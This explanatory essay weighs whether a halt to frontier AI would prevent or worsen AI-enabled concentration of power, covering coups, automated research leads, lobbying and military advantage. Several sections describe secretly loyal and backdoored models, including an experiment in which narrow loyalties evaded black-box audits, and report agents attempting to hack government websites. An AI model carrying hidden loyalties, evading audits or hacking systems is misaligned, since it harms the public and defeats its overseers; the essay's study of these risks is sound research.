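# Preventing AI-enabled concentration of power as a reason to halt frontier AI

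## What a halt to frontier AI is and what concentration of power means

A halt to frontier AI is a binding or agreed stop, temporary or indefinite, to the development of the most capable AI models. Campaigners have mostly argued for one because they fear that developers will lose control of systems they do not understand. Supporters also argue that a halt would stop any single company or government from using AI to gain power that nobody else can check. Opponents reply that a halt would protect whoever leads when it starts, and would give great power to whoever enforces it and decides when it ends.

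Each side may be right about some proposals and wrong about others. To tell which, a reader needs the terms first.

### Frontier AI, compute and open weights

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, together with the work of training their successors. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "general-purpose" for models that perform a wide variety of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess. Because the frontier moves, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines it by capability and sets no fixed threshold of model size or training compute. That definition works as a description but is awkward in a law, because a regulator learns what a model can do only after somebody has trained it. A developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it begins, so many halt proposals set their limits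 in terms of training compute.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes from specialised chips. During training, a developer's computers process large amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. The first stage, pre-training, takes the most compute, and post-training then refines the model's skills and behaviour. Engineers measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues (2025) estimate that sixteen H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) would need around a week to perform 10²² FLOP. Their draft treaty would have inspectors monitor training runs of about that size or larger.

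Compute is one of three main drivers of AI progress that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists, along with data and algorithms. It is also the easiest to police. People can copy data and ideas at almost no cost, but chips are physical objects. They also come from a very specific supply chain, as Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay on restraining AI development. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, and writes there for himself.)

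The amount of compute a company owns also limits how many copies of a model it can run at once. If two companies have equally good models but one can run ten times as many copies, that company is more powerful, and a ban on training does not remove that advantage.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with enough compute can then run it, and nobody can take the weights back. With a closed model, the developer decides who may use it and can cut a customer off.

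### The forms a halt can take

The best-known proposal is a ban on new training runs. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US-based nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that this would not affect systems already on the market or AI research in general. Other proposals would also ban some research. Under the kind of agreement that *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines, companies would have to give up frontier capabilities research but could still serve their existing models. Under either kind of halt, the company with the best model could keep selling it.

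A cap on training compute limits the size of a training run. If the cap is the same for everyone, companies below it may still train up to it. Under a freeze in place, nobody may train a stronger model than the one they already have, so every gap between companies remains while the freeze lasts. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats a cap as something signatories can raise step by step as agreed conditions are met. He also warns that a cap alone will not pause AI, because better data and algorithms will keep improving models under it. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by also restricting research on algorithms and prohibiting more than 10²³ FLOP of further post-training on models that predate the treaty.

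A ban on building data centres, the sites that house the chips, acts at an earlier stage. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, 2026) presented a US bill of this kind in March 2026. The ban would last until Congress put safeguards in place, including assurances that AI is safe, that workers share in the gains and that electricity prices do not rise. The bill would also ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries without comparable safeguards. A House version followed in June, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) described it as a temporary ban on building new data centres and expanding existing ones. On that description, existing chips could keep running, and their owners could presumably keep training on them. A company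 that had already built its data centres would therefore lose much less than one that was about to build.

Under an agreed slowdown, development continues at a deliberately reduced pace, so it is not strictly a halt, but people argue for it on many of the same grounds. The statement that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed in July 2026 falls into this category. The signatories did not ask for a stop or a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

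The risk of concentrating power also depends on how many parties have to stop. Carlsmith distinguishes individual restraint, where a single developer slows down by itself, for instance by using up its lead over rivals to spend more time on safety, from collective restraint, where several actors slow down because of an agreement or a regulator. He argues that the pressure to centralise power comes mostly from collective restraint, because somebody has to make sure that everyone else has stopped too. But a lone developer gains only as much time as its lead allows, so almost every serious halt proposal is collective and raises this worry about power.

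### Three kinds of concentrated power

Concentration of power means a shift of economic, political or military control to so few people that others can no longer check or remove them. Even a large, very profitable company does not meet this definition if courts can fine it and customers can leave it.

Power is already unequal, but it is still spread among many countries and companies. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, an article on how AI could produce unchecked power, counts almost 6 billion people in countries without free and fair elections. She also notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. These figures give a rough baseline for judging further concentration.

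The definition covers three cases which are easy to run together.

The simplest form is a company's power over its market, where one developer gets so far ahead that customers have no real alternative and rivals cannot catch up. The American market does not look like that yet. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the leading US developers as "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He was explaining why a six-week delay is damaging, so he had some reason to stress how close the race is, but he is also well placed to know.

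A small group may also gain control over its own state. It could do this abruptly, through an AI-enabled coup, using AI in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation it would otherwise need. It could also do it gradually. In a scenario from an interview with Hadshar, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, elections continue and voters grow richer while a handful of oligarchs behind the scenes settle foreign policy, direct investment and shape what people hear and believe. Because nobody openly seizes power, it would be hard to say when the public lost control.

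Finally, one state may come to dominate others if its lead in AI gives it an economic or military advantage they cannot match. Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Whether that lead is small or decisive depends on how fast AI is advancing and what it can do, and much of the disagreement is about these two questions.

The cases need separating because the same measure can improve one and worsen another. A government that requires a licence for every large training run reduces the power of companies and increases its own. If a small group later captures that government, it will also control the licensing. If the two leading states agree to a halt and police it jointly, neither may then dominate the other, but both may gain power relative to everyone else. Carlsmith, who supports building the capacity to restrain AI development, thinks it is not obvious whether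 some forms of restraint would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power. A proposal to prevent concentration of power therefore has to specify whose power it would limit, and over whom.

### From the 2023 letter to the politics of 2026

Concern about power was part of the case for a pause from the start. The signatories of the 2023 letter, eventually more than 31,000, wrote that decisions about AI's future "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute listed the concentration of economic power among the harms of AI. It also dismissed the worry that other countries would catch up, because six months was too short for that. This reassured people who feared losing a lead, but it is less reassuring to anyone who objects to the lead, since so short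 a pause would leave the leaders where they were.

The pause had not happened six months later, as MIT Technology Review (2023) recorded. That autumn Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit, hosted an online debate about pausing AI among forecasters and activists. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's summary of the debate, reports that the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant. The organisers could find nobody to argue for the letter's simple six-month pause. Some participants preferred a short stop timed just before AI became dangerous. Other proposals were a stop until a regulator existed and a total, indefinite stop. David Manheim, a participant, concluded afterwards that many opponents were arguing against something supporters had not proposed.

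Two objections from that debate are still current. One is that chips and methods accumulate during a pause, so capability jumps when it ends, an effect called overhang. The other is that a country or company that pauses alone gives up its lead.

Quintin Pope's contribution came closest to the present dispute. He thought the greatest threat from AI was that it centralises power, partly because AI systems may make more loyal subordinates than humans do. He would have supported rules that help small laboratories catch up with big ones, and opposed rules that concentrate AI in a few companies on the theory that those companies are safer. The blogger thought it silly to worry that a pause would lead to world dictatorship. In his view, global treaties usually fail because states do not sign them or because they do not work. The two positions are compatible, since a treaty too weak to create a dictatorship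 can still protect the leading companies from competition.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another statement, which now has more than 134,000 signatures. It calls for a ban on superintelligence, roughly AI that far exceeds human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it.

In 2026 the subject entered mainstream politics. Sanders presented the data-centre bill as a way to stop a "handful" of technology billionaires from deciding the future of democracy. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez to unveil data center moratorium bill*, Portuondo and Davidson (2026) thought it unlikely to advance in that Congress, though by Sanders's count more than 100 local communities had already passed their own moratoriums. By July, momentum for a pause or slowdown had reached a "historic tipping point", according to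 Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 30 November, after large Democratic gains in the midterm elections, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, asked Congress to give the US government authority to halt the development of AI systems temporarily. Campaigners had wanted governments to use such a power in 2023, but a halt might also protect Amodei's company as an incumbent.

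### Seven questions and an invented example

Anyone who has to judge whether a halt proposal would spread power or concentrate it can put seven questions to it:

1. What is the danger? By what steps could AI give a company, a small group or a state power that others cannot check?
2. Would a halt block those steps, or only delay them?
3. What exactly stops: training, research, new buildings, chip purchases, sales?
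4. Which companies gain?
5. Which states gain?
6. Who enforces the halt, who gives a developer approval to resume, and who can end it?
7. Would something other than a halt do the job better?

The order matters somewhat, because there is little point in working out who should enforce a halt that doesn't reduce the danger, and nobody can tell which companies would gain from a halt without knowing what it stops.

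The questions are easier to apply to a hypothetical example, in which the United States and China agree to a twelve-month halt on new frontier training runs. Company A leads the field. Company B is six months behind, meaning its best model is about as good as A's best model was six months ago. Company C has a tenth of A's compute.

The numbers are not far from real ones. Six months is a little more than the usual gap between American developers, as Amodei describes it, and a little less than the gap Finke gives between the United States and China, so B could stand for a trailing American company or a leading Chinese one. Twelve months is longer than either gap, and two rivals could conceivably keep to a halt of that length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower, and in one worked example finds that cooperation can hold through month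 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions and is not a forecast.

The agreement bans only new frontier training runs, so A, B and C may all go on selling their existing models, buying chips and hiring researchers. The word "frontier" is ambiguous, which negotiators could easily miss. It might refer to a run that would produce a model stronger than any in the world, in which case B may spend the year training up to A's level. Or it might refer to a run that would produce a model stronger than the company's own best, in which case B cannot train a stronger model for twelve months.

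## How AI could give one firm or state unchecked power

A halt on training can prevent a concentration of power only if that power would depend on models nobody has trained yet. If a president could dismantle the courts with today's models, or with the same models in wider use, the twelve-month halt in the invented example would not reduce the danger. There are broadly five routes to unchecked power, and for each it matters whether it needs models stronger than today's.

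Much of the recent argument about AI-enabled coups starts from *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation. They argue that leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to stage a coup with AI, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. They focus on AI that surpasses top human experts at the skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Their scenarios therefore require models stronger than today's, which leaves open whether weaker AI would also be enough for a coup.

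### AI in place of soldiers, officials and workers

Even a dictator depends on other people to carry the guns, process the paperwork and keep the economy running, and those people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that this need for cooperation spreads power through society, and that AI could remove it. In their scenario, AI systems become good enough to do the work, and then someone at the top makes them obey him personally, for instance by having the army's systems put his commands ahead of the law. A soldier's refusal would then make no difference, and a strike would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' work. The ruler could eventually replace even his own supporters, who might otherwise have turned on him.

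A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, when they could keep other forces from intervening, so someone attempting one with AI would not have to automate the whole army. Davidson and colleagues expect militaries to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but think competition could easily rush them.

In the least demanding version of this route, a government could, without weapons, use loyal AI for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and wear down its opponents until elections no longer threaten it. Language models can already read and sort messages in bulk, which used to take many officials. So this part probably doesn't require stronger models, only a government willing to use the ones it has. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon, Davidson and colleagues, 2026) reports that models already serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support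 targeting.

Replacing soldiers is harder, because it takes robots and weapons that work reliably without people and are manufactured in large numbers. Stronger models would help design and control these machines, so a halt on training might delay this, but it would not stop factories from making them. Replacing most of a country's workers would probably also take more capable models than today's.

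In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject the idea that even artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, promises a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, a ruler will always need some officials. But he may need far fewer, and a small staff is easier to fill with loyalists than a large one.

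### Exclusive access and secret loyalties

A small group could also gain power through exclusive access to the strongest models. Few organisations develop frontier AI, and Davidson and colleagues think that rising costs or government centralisation could leave even fewer. Inside one of these organisations, a chief executive or official could claim sole use of the newest model on grounds of security or productivity. They could use it to plan strategy, find legal weaknesses in a constitution, or hack into the army's autonomous systems. They could also use it to design weapons without involving human staff who might blow the whistle.

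AI companies already have very large AI workforces. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that the effective workforce of each leading US laboratory would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. By August, Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) at any one time, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). These agents were doing research and engineering, though an agent is not equivalent to an employee. A ban on new training runs would not shrink this workforce or oblige Company A to share a model it had trained but not released.

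A halt would not end exclusive access, but it might prevent the development of a model strong enough to make that access dangerous. Models will probably reach that level sooner in some skills than in others, and hacking may be the first. Pistillo and colleagues report that misaligned agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, have already tried to hack government websites and other companies. A person could ask an agent to use the same skills.

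People inside a company may notice that their boss is keeping a model to himself, but a secret loyalty would be harder to see. Kwon and colleagues define a secretly loyal model as one that somebody has intentionally caused to advance a particular actor's interests, without disclosing this to the people who operate, audit or use it. The loyalty may be narrow, appearing only after a certain trigger, or so broad that the model looks for chances to help the actor in every interaction. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about a chief executive who has already replaced much of his staff with AI. He could direct these systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the one after, until secretly loyal systems were running military equipment. *AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper on tampering with models, places sophisticated loyalties among the more difficult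 attacks, but warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation when AI capabilities suddenly jump.

An AI model has already shown something resembling loyalty by accident. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it unintended.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three small open-weight models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users who showed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, and otherwise to behave as ordinary assistants. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70% of 200 test conversations with such users. The loyalty appeared at most once in 40 conversations when the user's views did not fit, and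 at most once in 100 when the conversation was about a different politician.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty using only questions put to the models. They used five techniques and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. An auditor who did not know which politician the model favoured detected nothing, even when told what would trigger the loyalty. For an auditor who did know, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 17%, depending on the model and the technique. An automated auditing tool also could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones without being given the politician's name.

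Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model rated random samples of 100 training conversations for how worrying they looked. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny, but finding a single tainted conversation would be enough to start an investigation. The check requires an auditor who can see the data, and an executive hiding a loyalty might well control who sees it.

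The models in the experiment are small, and their loyalty amounts to bad advice in one situation, which is some way short of what a coup would require. The loyalty also appeared less reliably in conversations that the automated tool ran. Lamerton and Roger did not try methods that inspect a model's internal workings, which might have detected the loyalty. Kwon and colleagues consider it an open question whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which the model decides when and how to act.

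A ban on large training runs would not stop someone from giving an existing model a narrow loyalty, which takes only modest further training. A loyalty that could let someone take control of a country probably requires stronger models. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note published by Forethought, Davidson says that such attacks become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, expects AI to reach this threshold before it becomes superhumanly persuasive or can control robots on a large scale. Once AI can train its own successors, a loyal model can pass its loyalty on to them without further help from the attacker.

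Banerjee thinks secret loyalties are easier to defend against than AI that develops bad aims by itself. One attacker is unlikely to have reached every company, so a government can have models from different companies check each other's work. There may also be only about 25 people whose influence is most urgent to test for. Lamerton and Roger are less hopeful about that test, because the auditor must try each name with many possible triggers, and there are soon too many combinations to test. Checking models against each other also stops working if one company gets so far ahead that it has no peers, which Banerjee thinks is more likely than not.

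### A small lead that becomes a large one

A company could get that far ahead if AI speeds up AI research. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describe how companies are handing this research over to AI agents. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1% six months earlier. People still set the direction and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. The companies expect to finish the handover between 2027 and 2028.

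Each further step in automating research speeds it up more than the last, because research can only go as fast as its slowest stage. If people's share of the work takes a fifth of the original time and AI does the rest almost instantly, research runs five times as fast as before. If the human share falls to a tenth, it runs ten times as fast. Anthropic reports that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so a company worried about its rivals has a strong reason to remove people from the process.

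Now suppose Company A's research becomes three times as fast, and Company B, six months behind, reaches the same point six months later. In those six months, A makes progress that would previously have taken eighteen. B then speeds up too, so it is never more than six months behind, but the gap in capability between their models is much larger than before. If the speed-up keeps increasing as models improve, this gap will keep growing. If the speed-up levels off, or B hires some of A's researchers and learns its methods, the gap may stop growing or shrink.

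There is some evidence that AI development is accelerating. Pistillo and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, which found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Internal AI systems are likely contributing to the speedup. But a lead grows only if rivals speed up less, and according to Amodei the leading American developers are still only months apart. The companies expect that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself", although a company that is raising money has an incentive to believe this. Outsiders might not notice if a company gained such a lead, because companies disclose their progress voluntarily and each uses its own measures.

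This route depends on stronger models most clearly of the five, because the lead consists of them. A halt that really stopped companies from improving their models would block it. The agreement in the invented example might not, because A's agents could spend the whole year on research and have better methods ready when the ban ends. It is much less certain that the feedback will ever be strong enough to give one company lasting dominance than that this route needs stronger models.

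### Profits that become political power

Companies could also escape control in a more ordinary way, by getting rich. *Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between regulators and the industry. Regulators learn what harm a new technology does mostly by watching people use it, and meanwhile the industry grows and becomes better able to influence politics. By the time regulators know which rules they want, the industry may be strong enough to block them.

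Callander argues that how far an industry can turn market power into political power depends on how many votes it and its suppliers can deliver, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it has, and whether its voters live where the electoral system makes them count. An industry with few employees and a bad reputation can still have plenty of money to spend on politics. His example is crypto, whose largest firms used their enormous market valuations to make the industry the biggest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Leading AI companies could soon have similar means. In a 2026 commentary for Asia Times, Derek Levine mentions stock-market listings that could value Anthropic and OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars each.

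Political power can then protect a company's position in the market. Callander argues that the first companies to become powerful will lobby for technical standards that favour their own approach. Later entrants would have to copy this approach to avoid hostile rules, and other approaches would go unexplored. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) treats the problem as already present and argues that the public will not be able to hold these companies to account unless it confronts their power.

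Levine warns that a few companies or states could use AI to shape what each person believes without anybody noticing, because an AI system, unlike a newspaper, can give different people different answers to the same question. He considers this danger more immediate than superintelligence. His remedy is more competition and transparency, and he explicitly rejects slowing AI down.

Companies can earn large profits and influence voters with the models they already sell, so a halt on training would leave this route open. A halt might lower the valuations that rest on hopes of better models, but only as a side effect. This conclusion is fairly secure. It is less clear whether the AI industry will win Callander's race, because he offers an argument and a precedent rather than a measurement. Local moratoriums on data centres suggest it has not won yet. Amodei's request for a federal power to halt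 AI does not settle the question, because Callander would expect early leaders to lobby for rules that suit them.

### Military superiority of one state

If a country's companies gain a large lead in AI, its government could use their models to speed up military research. Even without a coup, it might then acquire weapons or hacking abilities that a rival cannot counter, and make demands before the rival catches up. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that even if the government with the strongest AI remains legitimate, people outside its borders have no control over it. A coup could make things worse. One of the report's authors thinks that the best strategy for somebody who wanted to rule the world might be to first take over the country that leads in AI.

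This works only if the lead lasts long enough. Finke estimates a gap of about seven months between American and Chinese models, which is a short time to design a new weapon and build it in quantity. If research sped up threefold in the leading country first, that country would make twenty-one months of progress at the old pace in seven months, but its factories would not speed up as much. In the discussion of the Forethought report, one participant argued that a country with a big lead could probably end the international race soon, but conceded that this fails if the race is very tight.

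States could gain smaller military advantages without new models. Levine argues that states able to deploy AI on a large scale, such as China, may gain a significant strategic advantage from deployment alone. A state could also sabotage a rival's systems. *AI Integrity* gives the example of a drone with a backdoor, a hidden instruction that takes effect only under certain conditions. The drone would pass its tests and then fail to attack targets that carried the enemy's markings. Lamerton and Roger found a simple backdoor much easier to install than a loyalty, and their backdoor worked every time.

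Decisive superiority probably does depend on models stronger than today's, because a rival with comparable AI could counter most of what current models make possible. This is the least certain of the five verdicts, because there are no experiments to draw on and states keep their military uses of AI secret.

### Doubts about the threat

Some people who replied to the Forethought report accept that a coup is possible but question whether preventing one is a priority. One commenter considered a case in which an AI takeover, where AI systems seize control for themselves, would destroy nearly all of the future's value, and a human takeover would destroy a tenth of it. In that case, the commenter argued, anyone who puts the chance of an AI takeover above 10% should welcome a human takeover, because it would end the race that makes AI dangerous.

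The argument assumes that a coup is as likely to replace an AI takeover as a good outcome. The reply was that a coup leader has to trust AI to seize power for him while most people oppose him, which gives an AI with its own aims an excellent opportunity to take power itself. If it hands him the power anyway, its training probably went well, so an AI takeover was already unlikely. A coup would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. One of the report's authors also believes that rule by a single person might be even worse than an AI takeover.

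The same author suggested that the risk of coups might persuade people to slow AI down when evidence about misaligned AI does not. Another commenter, more cynically, thought leaders who believe in the risk might put their own allies in charge of AI companies, and perhaps speed up the race with China.

A more fundamental doubt is how quickly AI will transform society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect the transformation to take decades, because companies and institutions are slow to adopt new methods, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. A widely known tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.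 Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI.

Their argument is strongest against the idea that AI will replace soldiers, officials and workers, since it shows how slowly large organisations adopt technology they cannot fully trust. It also applies to weapons. It is weaker where the ruler does not mind mistakes, because a secret police force, unlike a hospital, can tolerate false alarms. It is also less relevant to AI companies, which adopt their own models quickly, as Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months illustrates. A chief executive with secretly loyal models would therefore not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

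In 2026, supporters and critics of the view that AI is a normal technology seem to agree that they differ on whether AI is continuous with earlier technologies. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says that the normal-technology view holds unless or until there is a discontinuity, and that he is not very worried about AI that improves itself. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) disagrees, arguing that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first, but that this does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. The gradual adoption seen so far doesn't settle the disagreement, because it would be expected under both views.

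Narayanan and Kapoor count growing concentration of power and support for authoritarian rule among AI's most pressing risks, according to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan tells policymakers to worry about unchecked capitalism instead of superintelligence, and warns that many proposed defences against superintelligence would themselves concentrate corporate and government power. If he is right, the main danger comes from companies and governments that widely use fairly ordinary models, and a ban on training stronger ones would do little about it.

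## The case that a halt would prevent dominance

A halt can only prevent the kinds of dominance that depend on stronger models, and the clearest of these is a small lead that grows into one nobody can close. To conclude that a halt would prevent it, one has to accept four premises:

1. Without a halt, one company or state will pull far ahead of the others.
2. Whoever is far ahead gains power that nobody can later take back.
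3. A halt stops the leader from pulling ahead.
4. People use the time to build checks that still work when development resumes.

If the first premise is 80% likely, and each of the other three is 80% likely given those before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 41%. A halt still postpones the danger if only the last premise is false.

### Who argues for which premise

Few people defend the whole argument. Bernie Sanders, the independent Vermont senator behind the main US bills, comes closest. In a Senate speech on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026), he argued that billionaires are investing in AI because it will increase their wealth and power exponentially. He said four AI companies would spend about $670 billion on data centres this year. Congress was far behind, he said, and a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up".

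He worried about a small group of very rich people, not about one company beating the rest. Musk, Bezos, Ellison and Zuckerberg could stay level with one another for decades while all of them pulled further ahead of everyone else, so evidence that AI companies keep overtaking each other would not reassure him.

Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who sponsors the House version of the data-centre bill, also worries about what governments do with AI. In the announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, she complained that the immigration agency ICE had worked with AI companies to surveil Americans, and blamed the lack of federal legislation. The surveillance she describes uses existing models. She seems to want to stop the data centres mainly as a way to get that legislation.

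Some pause advocates who mostly fear losing control of AI also cite authoritarian lock-in as a reason to pause. They argue that there may be a point of no return, for instance when AI starts to improve itself faster than people can follow, or when states come to depend on it militarily. They say the world is not ready for that and should halt development until it is. This argument mainly supports the premise that power gained through AI would be permanent.

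Carlsmith applies the argument to states. He says a government not convinced that AI might escape control would still have reason to join a halt, because a halt makes one nation less likely to try for military supremacy, and others less likely to go to war to prevent this. A halt could also give societies time to adopt AI while preserving checks and balances. But he presents these as arguments one can make, and his own most salient concern is that restraint would concentrate power.

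### How far ahead the leaders are

If one company were already pulling away, we should see it in test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Since then the lead has changed hands 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median model in that period led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at just over three months.

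In some of these changes, a company probably overtook its own model. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since March 2023. Its count is undated and may use a different edition of the index, so it is only a rough check. Still, a dozen changes in at most a few years is a lot for a field that one company is said to be close to dominating.

Open-weight models are also close behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had lagged the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich. By contrast, they say, nobody used the Chinese company DeepSeek's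 R1 model for economically valuable work during the excitement over DeepSeek in January 2025.

The lag is longer in some skills than in others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, in a finding from October 2026, and at about seven months for a visual reasoning test that uses photos of IKEA furniture. These tests are narrower than the general index, so they don't show that the overall gap has grown since May. But hacking is one of the skills somebody seizing power would most want, and the public has to wait longer than average for an equivalent model.

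In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, Leicht considers it fortunate that several private companies lead the field rather than one monopolist or a government. The companies compete for staff and must offer consumers something useful to keep their market share, which he thinks provides realistic checks and balances. He concedes that having private companies in charge also has drawbacks.

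The figures on money and computing power are less reassuring. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with Epoch's earlier projection. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue at more than $65 billion in August. In *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing's Biggest Gift*, a column attacking the moratorium, Lacalle (2026) claims that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, with the American share rising to 78% in the first half of 2026. He gives no source. The figures suit his argument that America would be throwing away its advantage, but they also suit Sanders's argument that too much is in too few hands.

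Open weights do little to reduce this concentration, because only those with a great many chips can run a model like GLM 5.3 at large scale.

States show a similar pattern to companies, but the gaps are longer. According to Epoch AI, every model to reach the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, in line with Finke's estimate, but the lag has ranged from four months to fourteen, which is longer than the twelve-month halt in the invented example.

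Test scores can also understate a company's lead. An index can only rank models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept a much stronger model to itself would not appear far ahead. A lag measured in months is also a poor guide to the gap in capability if the leader's research is speeding up. The best reason to think that short gaps may not stay harmless is that the share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has jumped to 26%.

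The premise therefore depends on who is expected to dominate. If a single company is, the premise is a forecast about automated research, and there is little evidence for it so far. The evidence would be much stronger if leading models began to hold their position for many months, or if open-weight models fell a year behind instead of four months. If a small group of very large American companies is expected to dominate, much of that has already happened, although courts, elections and competition with each other still constrain those companies.

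### Whether anyone could take the power back

OpenAI led for a year with GPT-4, the longest lead on record, but lost it without turning it into lasting power. GPT-4 did little of OpenAI's research, so the lead did not speed that research up much. A company that led for a year with a model that did most of its research would be in a much stronger position, but this has not happened yet.

Some evidence suggests that politics can still restrain the industry. In October, *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece by campaigners in Common Dreams, claimed that technology companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to elect sympathetic members of Congress. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Two weeks later several of them, including Jim McGovern, the party's senior member on the House Rules Committee, called for a national moratorium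 at a press conference, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). An industry beyond anyone's control would not face this pressure. Yet the same opinion piece complained that most Democrats were still dithering, and the industry would be much richer by the time a law passed.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that the power would be permanent. If a dominant company could be broken up or regulated afterwards, it would make sense to wait and see whether one emerges, but if it couldn't, a halt has to come first, while the evidence is still poor. This is probably the best reply to someone who points to the seven-week leads and says nothing is wrong yet.

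Leicht would answer that a halt is also hard to undo. He thinks AI is developing under unusually favourable conditions, with several companies competing and democracies controlling most of the supply chain. If a pause crashed the AI market, investors who had lost their money might not return, others might take over, and the industry that regrouped could be less democratic. He cannot show that this would happen, just as pause advocates cannot show that dominance is coming. But because a halt could also be an irreversible mistake, uncertainty alone is not a reason to stop.

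### The AI Data Center Moratorium Act

The best-known attempt to turn the concentration-of-power argument into law is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March 2026. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres. A site counts as one if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. Regardless of use, a site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-power server racks or liquid cooling.

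The moratorium would bar builders from starting new work or continuing work on half-finished sites. The bill does not define upgrading, but it counts server racks as part of a data centre, so replacing old chips with newer ones might well count as an upgrade. This would make the moratorium much stricter than a ban on new buildings. The bill would not stop anyone from running an existing data centre or training a new model there.

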